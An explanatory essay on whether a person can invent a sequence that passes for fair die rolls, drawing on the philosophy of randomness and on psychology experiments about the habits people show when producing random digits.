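# Can a Person Invent a Convincing Random Sequence, and Can an Observer Tell It from the Rolls of a Fair Die?

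## What does it mean to say that a sequence is random?

Suppose a person hands over a list of twenty digits, each from 1 to 6, and says that a fair die produced them. The claim may be true, or the person may have copied the digits from a printed table or made them up without dice, coins or any other device. A list made up in this way is an *invented sequence*. A *forger* is someone who invents or copies a list and wants an observer to believe that it came from a fair die. How well a forger can do depends partly on what people produce when they try to be haphazard, which is a question for psychology. It also depends on how well the observer can infer the source of the digits, which is a question for probability theory and for epistemology, the study of knowledge and evidence. Both questions require a clear sense of the word "random", which people use to mean several different things.

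A *fair die* is a source that gives each of six faces with probability 1/6, with each roll independent of the others. Independence means that earlier results don't change the chances of the next one. After three sixes in a row, the probability of another six is still 1/6. A source can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. A weighted die has independent rolls but unequal chances. A machine that draws its first digit fairly and then counts upwards (3, 4, 5, 6, 1, 2 and so on) gives every face a probability of 1/6 at every position, but the first digit determines all the rest.

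### Every list of rolls is equally probable

The probabilities of independent events multiply. A fair die therefore produces any particular list of n rolls with probability (1/6)ⁿ, which for twenty rolls is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. The calculation makes no use of which digits the list contains. Twenty sixes in a row have exactly the same probability as

4 1 1 6 3 5 2 2 6 4 1 3 3 3 5 6 2 4 1 5.

Yet almost anyone would find the sixes astonishing but not the mixed list. *Probability and Randomness*, by the philosopher Antony Eagle, takes its explanation from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who used the example of a coin that lands heads a hundred times in a row. Laplace observed that people sort the possible results into regular ones, which follow an easily grasped rule, and irregular ones, which are far more numerous. A result seems extraordinary when it belongs to a very small class.

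Twenty rolls of a die can produce about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ different lists. Only six of them repeat a single face throughout, and about one in 230 million contains no more than two different faces, while about 85 per cent contain all six. An observer can therefore be nearly certain that a fair die will produce some mixed list, even though each particular mixed list has a negligible chance of appearing.

Every list belongs to a class that contains only that list, so if such classes counted, every result would be extraordinary. The small class must therefore be one that the observer can describe without copying out the digits. Mathematicians have built exact definitions of a patternless sequence on this idea.

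### Random processes and random products

A fair coin is as likely to land heads a hundred times in a row as to produce any particular jumbled series of a hundred tosses, with a probability of 1/2¹⁰⁰ for each. If the first series looks orderly and the second does not, the difference must lie in the series themselves. Eagle therefore distinguishes a *random process*, which produces outcomes by chance, whatever they look like, from a *random product*, which is a patternless sequence, whatever produced it.

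The coin that lands heads a hundred times is an example of a random process with an orderly product. Eagle also gives a less extreme example, in which someone rolls two fair dice repeatedly and writes 1 for a double six and 0 for anything else. Only about one entry in thirty-six will be a 1, so a gambler who always bets on 0 will win nearly every bet, even though chance alone decides each entry. Eagle suggests that people who hesitate to call this process random are judging the process by its product.

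The digits of π are the usual example of the opposite case, a disorderly sequence produced without chance. The logician John Venn used them to illustrate random character in a chapter on randomness that he added to the 1888 edition of *The Logic of Chance* (David and Edwards, 2001). Razeto and Rossi (2026) tested far more digits in *Can π generate itself?* They cut the 314 trillion digits then known into blocks and read each block as the position of a point in a square. If the points fall at random, the share that lands inside a quarter circle drawn in the square should be close to π/4. Some 22 trillion points gave an estimate for π of 3.14159313, which is 1.4 standard errors from the true value. Truly random points would miss by at least that much about 17 per cent of the time. Yet the definition of π fixes every digit in advance. A forger could fake die rolls by starting far along the expansion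 and dropping every 0, 7, 8 and 9.

Nobody has proved that the digits of π are *normal*, meaning that every block of a given length turns up equally often in the long run. Even if they are normal, they are not a random product by the strictest standard, which the philosopher Thomas Icard summarises as having no short description. A short program can print as many digits of π as anyone wants. Eagle would class such a sequence as *pseudorandom* because a fixed rule produces it and it passes the tests that an observer can carry out.

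*Chance versus Randomness*, Eagle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a cleaner case. A rule stretches a square to twice its width and half its height, cuts off the right half, stacks it on top of the left half, and repeats. At each step, we write 0 if a given point lies in the left half of the square and 1 if it lies in the right. For almost every starting point, the record has the statistical properties of fair coin tosses, although the rule involves no chance. The record is the point's starting horizontal coordinate written in binary.

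One could object that the starting point is itself chosen by chance. The entry replies that at most the first outcome would then happen by chance. That reply seems weak, since the starting coordinate already contains the whole record, so choosing the coordinate by chance would also choose the record by chance. But the example needs only a starting point that no chance process selected, and the mathematics allows that.

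These cases show why neither notion can be defined in terms of the other. If a random product were whatever a random process produces, a hundred heads in a row from a fair coin would count as patternless. Worse, if one person rolled a die and another happened to make up the same digits, the first list would be patternless and the second would not, even though the lists are identical.

A random process can't be defined as whatever yields disorderly results, because a fair coin would then stop being random whenever it landed on the same side many times in a row. A coin that someone tosses once and then melts down would be even harder to classify, because a single result is neither orderly nor disorderly, yet heads had a chance of 1/2. The encyclopedia entry illustrates the problem with a coin that someone places heads up on a table. The outcome is the same as that of a toss that lands heads,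 but it did not happen by chance.

The mathematician Richard von Mises made a more careful proposal, based on the results that a process *would* give in an unlimited series of trials. On this view, a process involves chance if that series would be disorderly and the frequency of each outcome would settle to a stable value. This deals with lucky streaks, but there may be no fact about how a coin would have landed on tosses that never take place. Some chance processes also have a pattern in the long run. If a sunny day makes another sunny day more likely, a gambler can exploit the record of the weather, even if each day's weather is a matter of chance. A defender of von Mises can look for independent events that underlie the weather, but there may not be any. Eagle concludes that the connection between disorder and chance is evidential, in that disorderly results give an observer some reason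 to suspect that a chance process produced them.

### Unpredictability and what the observer knows

A tumbling die may follow the laws of mechanics so strictly that a complete description of the throw would determine which face lands up, and some philosophers conclude that such devices involve no chance at all. Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, avoids this difficulty by defining randomness relative to a predictor. An event is random for a predictor who uses a given theory if everything the predictor knows about the present and past leaves the event's probability the same as the theory alone gives. Rolls of a fair die meet this condition for anyone who cannot measure the throw very finely. After watching nineteen rolls, such a person still gives each face a probability of 1/6 on the twentieth.

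A sequence can be unpredictable in this sense to one person but not to another. Eagle's example is the statistician Ronald Fisher's experiment with a woman who claimed she could taste whether the milk had gone into the cup before the tea. The experimenters serve her eight cups, four of them with the milk first, in an order that she must not be able to predict. The order is random for her but not for the experimenters, who need to know it to score her answers.

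A published table of random digits works the same way. Statisticians, pollsters and lottery administrators have for decades used *A Million Random Digits with 100,000 Normal Deviates*, reissued by RAND (2001). Each digit is as hard to guess as the last for someone who has never seen the book, but a reader who has it open at the right line can name every digit in advance, even though the digits' disorder and history are the same for both.

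Eagle judges unpredictability by the best theory available to a whole community of inquirers, not by one person's ignorance. The philosopher Timothy Williamson had described a weak chess player who can never foresee the moves of a much stronger opponent, though those moves are plainly not random. Eagle answers that this is only "personal unpredictability", a notion of little use to science. That seems right for the purposes of science, but the personal notion is the useful one for judging a list of supposed die rolls, because a forger has to get past one particular observer, who may or may not own the book.

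### Three questions about one list

An observer who sees the twenty digits can ask whether the list looks random, whether a random process made it, and whether that process was a fair die. These questions are easy to confuse, but a "yes" to one does not guarantee a "yes" to the next. For example, the digits of π look random although no random process made them, and a fair die can produce twenty sixes in a row, which do not look random.

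The difference between a random process and a fair one is the easiest to overlook. RAND's engineers encountered it when they built an electronic roulette wheel. A source of irregular pulses, about 100,000 a second, drove a counter with 32 positions, and once a second the machine read the counter's position. Twenty positions stood for the digits 0 to 9, two for each digit, and the machine discarded readings from the other twelve. The early output showed biases, and the engineers modified the circuits several times before they produced the million digits in May and June of 1947.

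The machine still had small biases. A block of 125,000 digits produced just after a careful tune-up passed a test of whether all ten digits came up equally often. A perfectly fair source would show deviations at least as large 74 per cent of the time. For a block produced after a month of continuous running, the figure was 2 per cent, and the balance of odd and even digits was worse. The machine had been drifting, although the routine electronic checks found nothing wrong. RAND evened out the frequencies by adding each digit to the corresponding digit on the preceding punched card and keeping only the last figure of the sum. The machine had always been a random process, but not quite a fair one. Its deviations were all under 2 per cent, far too small to notice in a list of twenty digits.

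Whether a list is *convincing* therefore depends on whom it has to convince and what tools that observer has. A list copied from RAND's table may satisfy a friend who glances at the page and a statistician who counts how often each digit follows each other digit, but not a librarian who has a copy of the table. Specifying the observer matters all the more because people are poor at judging disorder by eye.

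The observer also needs a way to say how far the digits should shift an opinion about their source. The *odds* on a hypothesis against a rival are its probability divided by the rival's: *prior odds* are the odds before the observer counts the evidence, and *posterior odds* are the odds afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. The three quantities fit together in one rule:

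posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

A fair die gives every list of twenty rolls the same probability, so one list can be stronger evidence against the die than another only if some rival source makes it more probable. An observer who starts at 10 to 1 in favour of a fair die and sees a list that is five times as probable if a forger wrote it ends at 2 to 1. Twenty sixes are strong evidence against a fair die because a die that always lands on six is certain to produce them, while no equally simple rival makes the mixed list probable.

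## What do people write when asked for random digits, and why?

People who invent digits have habits that make some lists much more probable than they would be from a fair die, so an observer can test whether a list came from a person or a die. Psychologists have measured these habits since the early 1950s. They agree fairly well on what the habits are, but much less on what causes them.

### The task and the habits

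In the usual experiment, a person produces one digit at each beat of a metronome and tries to make the series random. The instructions often ask people to imagine drawing a numbered slip from a hat, putting it back and shaking the hat before the next draw, as in the example in Lancaster University's *Random generation performance*. In *A cognitive fingerprint in human random number generation* (Schulz, Baier and colleagues, 2021), people said digits from 1 to 9 aloud, one a second. *An improved modeling approach to investigate biases in human random number generation* (Angelike and Musch, 2025) uses data from 830 people who each clicked 200 digits on a three-by-three grid, one every 1.5 seconds.

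The *mental dice task* comes closest to faking die rolls. Lesaffre, Kuhn and colleagues (2018), in *Magic Performances*, gave it to 261 psychology students in London as part of three studies of magic shows and paranormal belief. A beep sounded once a second, 66 times, and at each beep the students imagined throwing a die and wrote down the number on top. In 66 rolls, 65 can repeat the roll before, so a fair die gives about 11 repetitions on average. The students averaged 5.42, and 5.63 when they did the task again after the show.

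At that rate, a list of twenty invented digits would contain one or two repetitions, while a list from a fair die averages a little over three. (The mixed list of twenty digits in the previous section has four.) The students' counts also varied more than counts from a fair die, with a standard deviation of 4.28 against 3.0, so some students must have repeated digits about as often as a die does and others hardly at all.

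Mohr, Koutrakis and Kuhn (2015) found in *Priming psychic and conjuring abilities of a magic demonstration influences event interpretation* that students repeated digits less often if they had read that the performer was a psychic rather than a conjuror. This difference did not appear in the later, larger series.

In 1960 Bakan asked 70 undergraduates to produce the heads and tails they would expect from 300 independent tosses of an unbiased coin. They filled in boxes marked H or T on a form, according to Neuringer (1986), in *Can People Behave "Randomly"?* The students switched between heads and tails too often. Falk and Konold (1997), in *Making Sense of Randomness*, report an average alternation rate of 0.59, compared with the 0.5 expected from a fair coin. Over 300 tosses, that means about 176 switches instead of 150, and an average run of 1.7 tosses instead of 2. The other studies of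 invented coin sequences that Falk and Konold collected found rates between 0.56 and 0.61.

To study counting, Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues taught people new syllables laid out in a row or a grid, then asked them for random series of those syllables (*Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, 2024). The table includes their results for the row.

| Habit | What the researchers counted | People | Chance | Source |
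|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few repetitions | Places where an imagined die repeats | 8% | 17% | Lesaffre and colleagues |
| Cycling | Digits produced before all nine have appeared | 16.0 | 25.5 | Angelike and Musch |
| Moving to a neighbour | Changes that go to the next item in the row | 46% | 29% | Castillo and colleagues |
| Keeping direction | Changes that reverse direction in the middle of the row | 41% | 54% | Castillo and colleagues |
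| Favourite patterns | Effective number of different three-digit blocks in 200 digits | 139 | 165 | Angelike and Musch |
| Too many alternations | Imagined coin tosses that differ from the one before | 59% | 50% | Falk and Konold |

The chance figures for cycling, neighbours, direction and patterns come from shuffling each person's answers, which preserves how often each item appears but not the order. A fair die takes 14.7 rolls on average to show all six faces. When it changes face, it moves to a neighbouring number a third of the time. The figures for favourite patterns are the number of equally common blocks that would have the same entropy, a standard measure of variety.

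Someone who uses every digit before reusing any will rarely write the same digit twice in a row, so an observer can't treat cycling and a lack of repeats as independent signs of invention.

The instructions may also exaggerate the effect. *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences* (2024), which describes the original experiment, reports that the 830 people who clicked digits had first seen examples of repetitive patterns to avoid. But the instructions for the mental dice task, as the researchers describe them, included no such warning, and people still repeated numbers only half as often as chance would produce.

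### What fifteen early experiments could settle

In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach claimed that people can't produce a random series even when they try. *Generation of Random Sequences by Human Subjects* (Wagenaar, 1972) reviewed the 15 experiments that had since tested the claim. Nearly all of them found systematic departures from randomness, and most found too many alternations.

The one clear exception was a 1955 experiment by Ross, whose subjects stamped cards with an X or an O. Wagenaar suspected that the equipment affected the result. It was easier to keep using the same stamp than to pick up the other, which may have cancelled out the usual urge to alternate.

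The review established little beyond the existence of the habits. The experiments offered between 2 and 26 alternatives, asked for between 20 and 2,520 responses, and tested between 2 and 124 people. Some people spoke their answers and others wrote them down, which left earlier answers in view. No two experiments differed in only one respect, so when their results disagreed, nobody could say why. Two studies found that a faster pace made people's answers less random, and a third found the opposite. Some experimenters reported that people favored symmetrical patterns, while others reported that people avoided them.

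Randomness was also hard to measure. A single regularity shows that a series isn't random, but no finite number of tests can rule out every regularity. Wagenaar's example is the alphabet repeated over and over, which uses every letter equally often but is completely predictable. He concluded that the evidence didn't favor any one theory of the habits.

### Strings meant to convince another person

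Most of these experiments ask people only to be random. In *Algorithmic complexity for psychology*, Gauvrit, Singmann and colleagues (2014) gave people a task closer to a forger's. They asked 34 adults to write ten letters, using A, B, C and D, that would make another person believe the string was truly random. The participants worked at their own pace and emailed their answers.

The researchers scored each string by its *algorithmic complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. No procedure can compute this exactly for every string, so they estimated it by running hundreds of billions of small, randomly chosen programs and recording what each one printed before it stopped. If a share D of those programs prints a given string, its estimated complexity is −log₂ D, so a string printed twice as often is one bit simpler.

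The participants' strings were, on average, more complex than the average of all possible ten-letter strings, though they fell short of the maximum. Chance sometimes produces a fairly orderly string, such as one with four As in a row, and people avoid writing these.

This seems to conflict with earlier work, cited by Castillo and colleagues, which found that invented sequences are usually easier to compress than random ones. The most likely explanation is the difference in length. A person can avoid every visible pattern over ten letters, but starts to repeat the same patterns over several hundred. A forger who writes only twenty digits is closer to the first case, and may give himself away by being too consistently disorderly.

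### Personal habits

The sequences people write differ from person to person. Schulz and colleagues collected two sequences of 300 digits from each of 115 people, with a 40-minute break in between, and tried to tell from the digits alone whether two sequences had the same author.

They first scored how strongly each possible pattern of up to six digits was present in a sequence. Near misses also counted, so 3 4 2 1 added to the score for 4 3 2 1. Two sequences with similar scores across the patterns were likely to come from the same person. The researchers left out patterns with immediate repeats because people use them too erratically to be informative.

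They measured success by the *area under the curve*, where the curve plots correct matches against false ones as the standard for declaring a match is relaxed. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen pair of sequences by the same author looks more alike than a randomly chosen pair by different authors. Guessing gives 50 per cent and a perfect method gives 100. Six-digit patterns gave 96.5 per cent.

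If the method had to match one sequence against the second sequences of all 115 people, and its errors were spread evenly, about four of the 114 wrong candidates would look more similar than the right one. The 96.5 per cent figure is therefore not how often the method names the right author.

Much of the information lay in how often each person used each digit, which alone gave a performance of 91.8 per cent, although the instructions had asked for all digits equally often. Counting near misses mattered for longer patterns. When the researchers accepted only exact matches, performance peaked at 94.4 per cent with pairs of digits and fell to chance with blocks of six. The most common personal favourites included 3 2 1, 7 8 9 and 5 7 9.

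The habits lasted for at least a week in 20 people who came back, although some fading could have gone undetected in so small a group. The habits did not seem to come from familiar numbers. People's birth dates appeared no more often in their own sequences than in other people's. The same was true of telephone numbers and postcodes, though the researchers had those for only 20 people. Schulz and colleagues conclude that each person has an individual way of generating digits. However, their method compares people with one another and does not test whether a given list came from a person or a die.

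### A mistaken idea of chance

People may have the wrong idea of what chance looks like. The best-known version of this explanation is the *representativeness heuristic* of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. As *Generating randomness* summarises it, people expect short sequences to have the properties of long ones. A long series of coin tosses contains about half heads, so people expect nearly the same balance in ten tosses, and they produce it by switching sides whenever one side gets ahead. In *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation*, Shteingart and Loewenstein (2016) found that invented sets of ten tosses contained exactly five heads more often than the roughly one time in four expected by chance.

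Unlike theories about memory or habit, this account predicts that the error will remain when people judge a sequence instead of producing one. Falk tested this in 1975 by asking people to rate the randomness of sequences of 21 symbols with different alternation rates. Their ratings peaked at a rate of 0.6. On a standard measure of how hard it is to predict each symbol from the one before, sequences score highest at 0.5, and rates of 0.4 and 0.6 score equally. People could see the whole sequence, so poor memory for their own earlier answers can't explain the result.

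It is less clear whether the same idea guides a person in both tasks. Falk found moderate correlations between people's answers on different randomness tasks, but Wiegersma found low ones or none. As Falk and Konold point out, many people can recognise a scene that they cannot draw. Conversely, people may be unable to perceive whether their own sequence is random enough, as Sexton and Cooper (2014) mention in *An architecturally constrained model of random number generation*.

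Wagenaar proposed that researchers ask people to pick out the truly random series from a set. In two of the five reports he had, people could do it, though one of the two used fakes that were too obvious. In the other three, they could not. On balance, the evidence supports the idea that people misjudge how often random sequences alternate. But that doesn't explain why people keep producing counting sequences such as 7 8 9, which hardly anyone thinks look especially random.

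### Memory and overdue digits

Kareev's explanation starts from the limits of short-term memory. A person who tries to keep heads and tails in balance can do so only over the last few tosses, and the shorter the stretch, the more often the tosses must alternate. If a stretch of n tosses contains equal numbers of heads and tails in random order, two neighbouring tosses differ with probability

n / (2(n − 1)).

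This comes to 0.6 for a stretch of six, almost exactly the rate people produce, and 0.505 for a stretch of 100. The account therefore predicts that people with a shorter memory span should alternate more, which a general dislike of runs does not predict.

Other researchers have argued the opposite, that people remember too much. Someone who immediately forgot every answer would have nothing to react to, so each answer would be independent of the ones before it. Wagenaar found in a separate study that distraction and a heavier memory load made people's sequences more random, which fits this view. Falk and Konold reconcile the two positions by suggesting that people remember enough to react to recent answers but too little to balance a whole series.

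Angelike and Musch's model puts numbers on these reactions. It revises an earlier model by Yousif and colleagues, which had one parameter for repetition and another for switching between low and high digits. Angelike and Musch replaced the second with a parameter for distance and added a third for cycling. At each step, every digit gets a weight

exp(εr + δd + β log₂ g),

and the probability of choosing it is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Here r is 1 if the digit would repeat the last one and 0 otherwise, d is its distance from the last digit on the grid, and g is the number of turns since the person last used it. Someone who behaved like a fair source would have all three parameters, ε, δ and β, at zero.

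The average values were −0.41 for repetition, −0.32 for distance and 0.77 for cycling. The cycling value means that a digit last used eight turns ago is more than four times as likely as one last used two turns ago, if both are equally far from the previous digit. The original model predicted a person's next digit 14.1 per cent of the time and the new one 26.5 per cent, compared with 11.1 per cent for guessing. Most of the gain came from cycling, which makes sense because knowing which digits are overdue narrows the choice much more than knowing that someone won't repeat a digit, which rules out only one of nine.

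In the model, cycling also accounts for much of the shortage of repetitions. The remaining aversion to repeating is modest on average, and some people show none. These people rarely repeat a digit because other digits seem overdue, much as a gambler bets on a number that hasn't come up for a while.

The model describes the habit without explaining it, and it misses some of the structure. Its simulated sequences take about as long as people's to use all nine digits, but their three-digit blocks are more varied, as expected, because the model doesn't include personal favourites such as 5 7 9. Its distance parameter also doesn't measure counting, because 3 and 4 are far apart on the grid although they are consecutive numbers, while 1 and 4 touch.

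### Suppressed habits or mental sampling

Counting fits better with theories about habit. According to the *schema account*, which goes back to the psychologist Alan Baddeley, people produce digits by following well-learned routines, such as adding one, and switch to another routine when they notice the series starting to look too regular. In a related theory, digits are linked by association, and a controller suppresses the strongest links. Both theories predict that people will fall back on routine when they have less time or attention. Baddeley found that a faster pace made sequences more patterned, although the early studies did not all agree.

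Angelike and Musch report from earlier research that people avoid repetition, by contrast, to about the same extent whatever the pace or the mental load. If avoiding it took effort, people would repeat more when hurried. *Joint Cognition* (2016) describes a proposal that the mind automatically suppresses an answer it has just given. That would explain why speed makes little difference, but the suppression would have to last for several answers, because people in the 830 clicked sequences also returned too rarely to the digit they had used three places earlier.

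Castillo and colleagues explain counting without appealing to routines. They propose that people invent a sequence and judge probabilities with the same mental process, called *local sampling*, which resembles a family of statistical methods. The process starts from one item, considers another, usually nearby, and is more likely to move there if that item is probable. In the version that fitted best, the process also has momentum, so a step upwards tends to lead to another.

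The theories make different predictions when people have no routines to use. Nobody has a habit of reciting syllables learned a few minutes ago, yet people moved to neighbouring syllables in the row 46 per cent of the time, against 29 per cent by chance, as local sampling predicts. Local sampling also implies that people can follow an uneven distribution. When Castillo and colleagues asked for random heights of British men or women, most people could spread them evenly on request or cluster them around the average as real heights do. The schema account explains only how people try to be unpredictable, not how they match a target distribution.

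Small steps alone reduce the number of reversals, but not in the middle of a range, where there is as much room above as below. Momentum should reduce them there too. People reversed direction in the middle only 41 per cent of the time, both with heights and with the row of syllables, compared with just over half by chance.

The comparison of computer models was less one-sided. The local sampling model fitted 14 of 20 people best when they spread heights evenly, and 15 of 20 when they followed the true distribution. With the row of syllables, the schema model fitted 19 of 20 people best, because it was the only one that repeated items as rarely as they did. Castillo and colleagues consider this comparison generous to the schema model, since they granted the assumption that people form new routines within minutes.

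Local sampling explains well why people count up and down, but it explains poorly why they avoid repetition, which is the habit that matters most for dice. It failed to account for that habit in the task most like rolling a die, which used a short row of equally likely items. In the grid of syllables, people no longer clearly favoured neighbours or kept their direction.

### The short stretches of chance that people meet

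Hahn and Warren argued in 2009 that the supposed mistake reflects real experience, because people meet chance in short stretches and can attend to only a few outcomes at a time. In 20 tosses of a fair coin, written as 0s and 1s, a block of four can start in 17 places, so every block of four appears on average 17/16 times. But 0000 overlaps with itself, so five zeros in a row contain it twice and six contain it three times. Its appearances therefore cluster, and more lists have none. About 53 per cent of lists lack 0000, while only about 25 per cent lack 0001. Someone who notices only whether a block appears would be right to find 0000 rarer than 0001.

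On this account, invented sequences should look nearly normal when researchers count how many contain each block, even if the average number of times a block appears is wrong. Warren, Gostoli and colleagues (2017), in *A Re-Examination of "Bias" in Human Randomness Perception*, tested this with 12 students, who watched 600 random binary digits and then typed 600 of their own in groups of 20. A given block of four identical digits appeared about 0.7 times per group, compared with an expected 1.06. Yet the share of groups containing each of the 16 possible four-digit blocks closely tracked the share expected from a fair coin, with a correlation of 0.97. The researchers confirmed that even a slightly unfair source would noticeably lower this correlation.

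They then had 72 people invent sequences before and after watching random ones. They modelled the invented sequences as flips of a fair coin, except that after three identical outcomes, the run ended with a probability fitted to the data. That probability was about 0.76 before watching and 0.62 afterwards, compared with 0.5 for a fair coin. Warren and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the bias is temporary and depends on experience, rather than being a fixed misconception. However, no group invented two sets of sequences without watching anything in between, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

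Hahn and Warren's argument explains why people find long runs surprising, but a person who breaks runs three times out of four draws the wrong conclusion from that surprise. Although 0001 turns up in more short lists than 0000, a 1 is no more likely than a 0 after 000.

The argument is much weaker for a die than for a coin. In twenty rolls, a particular repetition such as 6 6 appears at least once in about 38 per cent of lists, and a particular change such as 6 5 in about 42 per cent. Someone who had learned about dice from such lists would have little reason to halve the number of repetitions, as the students in the mental dice task did. The tendency to choose digits that seem overdue explains the missing repetitions much better.

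## Can practice, rewards or a mental method make a person's sequence pass?

Most people in these experiments had no training and nothing to gain from doing well. A forger may practise for hours, has a reason to try hard, and can use tricks such as reciting the digits of π.

### Learning from statistical feedback

Neuringer suspected that people fail to produce random sequences because nobody has taught them how. He asked seven students at Reed College to press the keys 1 and 2 as randomly as possible, in 60 trials of 100 presses each. Every student's trials differed significantly from a computer's random numbers on at least two of five statistics.

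The students then saw their results on five statistics after each trial. One measured how evenly the four possible pairs (1 1, 1 2, 2 1 and 2 2) occurred, and another did the same for presses two places apart. A third counted switches between the keys. The last two measured whether the presses in one trial were related to those in the same positions one or two trials earlier.

A fair coin may switch sides 43 times in one set of 100 tosses and 56 times in another, so someone who switches 50 times in every trial is too regular. Neuringer therefore divided the computer's scores on each statistic into five equally common classes and required the students to spread their own scores evenly across them. The experimenter coached the students and offered $15 for success. All seven eventually produced 60 consecutive trials that the tests could not distinguish from the computer's. They needed between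 166 and 483 trials of feedback, which took less than six hours on average.

In a second experiment, four high-school students with no statistical training received feedback on ten statistics and much less coaching. They matched the computer on all ten, but too many of their trials had extreme scores. Neuringer added columns for extreme scores to the feedback table, and all four then passed a stricter test. Each had done roughly 1,400 to 2,100 trials by then.

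To find out whether the students had learned more than how to meet the table's criteria, Neuringer ran eight tests they had never seen on their last 60 trials. Two students passed all eight and the other two passed six each. Together they failed four of 32 tests, while a perfectly random source would fail 1.6 on average. He then joined each student's last 60 trials into one series of 6,000 presses. All four students passed the tests of overall balance, runs and neighbouring presses, but failed the tests on blocks of four and five presses. Their presses also still depended on the presses four and five places earlier.

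The students had therefore learned something more general than the ten statistics, but their sequences were still not random. Luck also helped them a little, because training stopped as soon as a student passed. The remaining flaws showed up clearly only in thousands of presses, and a forger may need to write only twenty digits, which is too few to show them clearly.

The skill partly faded without feedback. When the seven undergraduates from the first experiment again worked without the table, two still passed all five tests. The group failed one test on average, compared with four before training.

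Neuringer came closest to matching dice. He practised with the digits 0 to 9, using feedback from 30 statistics, until he passed every one. He was his own only subject and was unusually committed. Wolfram, in *Human generation of randomness*, also reports from experience that modest practice produces quite good sequences of 0s and 1s, but he gives no data.

A forger who works on paper can give himself feedback by counting repetitions and changing a few digits. But if he gives every list of twenty rolls exactly three repetitions, which is about the average, an observer who sees many lists would have good reason to be suspicious. A fair die gives exactly three only about a quarter of the time.

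### Paying people to escape detection

In *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017) recruited 638 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to imitate a fair coin. Most wrote 50 strings of eight tosses, with 30 seconds for each string. The researchers told participants that an algorithm would examine their tosses, and that they would be paid only if it could not confidently identify the tosses as human-made.

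Some people made little effort, so the researchers excluded 167 who had written the same string more than five times. The remaining 471 people switched between heads and tails 52.7 per cent of the time, much closer to the 50 per cent expected of a fair coin than the 59 per cent in Bakan's experiment. After three tails in a row, they wrote heads 52 per cent of the time. In a 1997 study by Rapoport and Budescu, people did so 70 per cent of the time.

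The threat of losing payment may have helped, but nobody did the same task without it. Excluding a quarter of the participants probably made the results look better. People also had habits that the averages don't show. For example, 57 per cent of their strings began with heads, and after tails, heads, tails, they chose heads 60 per cent of the time.

To measure how predictable these habits made people's tosses, Kleinberg and colleagues tabulated how often people wrote each of the 256 possible strings of eight tosses. They used the table to predict the eighth toss from the first seven, and scored each prediction by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50 per cent scores 0.25. The table scored 0.2439, which means its predictions typically differed from 50 per cent by about 8 percentage points.

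The table also helped to tell human strings from computer-generated ones, with a score of 0.2422. After seeing a single string of eight tosses, an observer who started with even odds would typically be only about 59 per cent confident in one answer or the other. The observer can learn much more from fifty strings by the same person.

Most of the predictability did not come from a simple tendency to alternate. A model in which each toss makes the opposite result more likely next time achieved only 13 per cent of the table's improvement over guessing. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019), a later version of the work, reports 24 per cent for the best model. A forger who corrects only his rate of alternation may therefore leave most of the useful clues in place.

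The same table predicted almost as well what another group wrote for a coin marked "r" and "2" instead of heads and tails. An observer can therefore learn what to look for from people other than the person who invented the sequence.

### Different instructions and real opponents

The wording of the request matters too. *Instruction effects on randomness in sequence generation* (2023) describes an experiment in which 388 people each made 1,000 choices between heads and tails. Different groups had to choose randomly, choose freely, be as irregular as possible, imagine tossing a coin, or guess which of two coins was darker. (The coins in the guessing task were in fact equally dark.)

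The researchers measured how uncertain each choice remained once the previous three were known. This *conditional entropy* is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a completely predictable series. They estimated it from blocks of 200 choices, which are so short that a fair coin would average only about 0.97. The median was 0.94 for people who tried to be irregular, 0.92 for those who imagined a coin, 0.84 for those who were simply asked to choose randomly, 0.82 for those who guessed and 0.75 for those who chose freely.

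The participants' pay did not depend on how random their choices were, which may explain why some people pressed the same key for long stretches. People asked to choose randomly had an average run of about three, compared with two for a fair coin, whereas most people who invent coin tosses make runs that are too short. The researchers suggest that the request for irregularity worked well partly because its wording implied that someone would look for a pattern, as an observer would in a forger's sequence.

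A competitive game can create the same pressure without any mention of randomness. In *matching pennies*, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so each player can exploit a predictable opponent. Budescu and Rapoport found in 1992 that people who played this game produced sequences that were more random than those of people asked to produce a random sequence.

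In *Characterizing human random-sequence generation*, Wong, Merholz and Maoz (2021) tested whether the improvement lasts. Students chose rock, paper or scissors at random 200 times, played 200 rounds against a computer that searched their moves for patterns, then chose at random another 200 times. The researchers scored each sequence by how much a compression program could shorten it. A score of 1 matches the average for a computer's random sequences, and 95 per cent of those sequences score between 0.973 and 1.027.

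The students' average score rose into this range during the game and fell below it afterwards. Telling students that they had to be random to win made no detectable difference. The students' runs were still longer after the game than before it, so they seem to have kept that lesson but lost others. Their sense of having improved did not match the change in their scores.

Wong and colleagues' conclusion that people can match a computer's random sequences during such a game seems too generous, because the range describes individual sequences, and the average of about fifty truly random sequences would lie much closer to 1. The game scores are better evidence. Players started with 100 points, gaining one for each win and losing one for each loss. A truly random player would finish with 100 on average whatever the computer did, but the students averaged between 75 and 79. Only 7 of 99 beat the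 computer, which must have found patterns that the compression score missed.

Human opponents may not punish patterns so reliably. Kleinberg and colleagues analysed nearly 30,000 sequences of six throws from a rock-paper-scissors game on Facebook. Players chose rock 37 per cent of the time and scissors 29 per cent. A table of common sequences distinguished their throws from random ones about as well as the earlier table did for coin tosses.

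### The dispute over Persaud's claim

Persaud's 2005 paper was titled *Humans can consciously generate random number sequences*. Bains (2008), in *Random number generation and creativity*, repeated the experiment with a larger group of highly numerate people, who called out digits from 0 to 9. Their sequences were substantially non-random. Figurska, Stańczyk and Kulesza also repeated it, with special care over laboratory procedure, and titled their 2008 reply *Humans cannot consciously generate random numbers sequences*.

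The critics had the easier task because they needed to find only one clear regularity. Regularities are easier to miss in a small sample or with an undemanding test. The results from Neuringer's trained students could seem to support either title, because their sequences passed in trials of 100 presses but failed when he joined the trials together.

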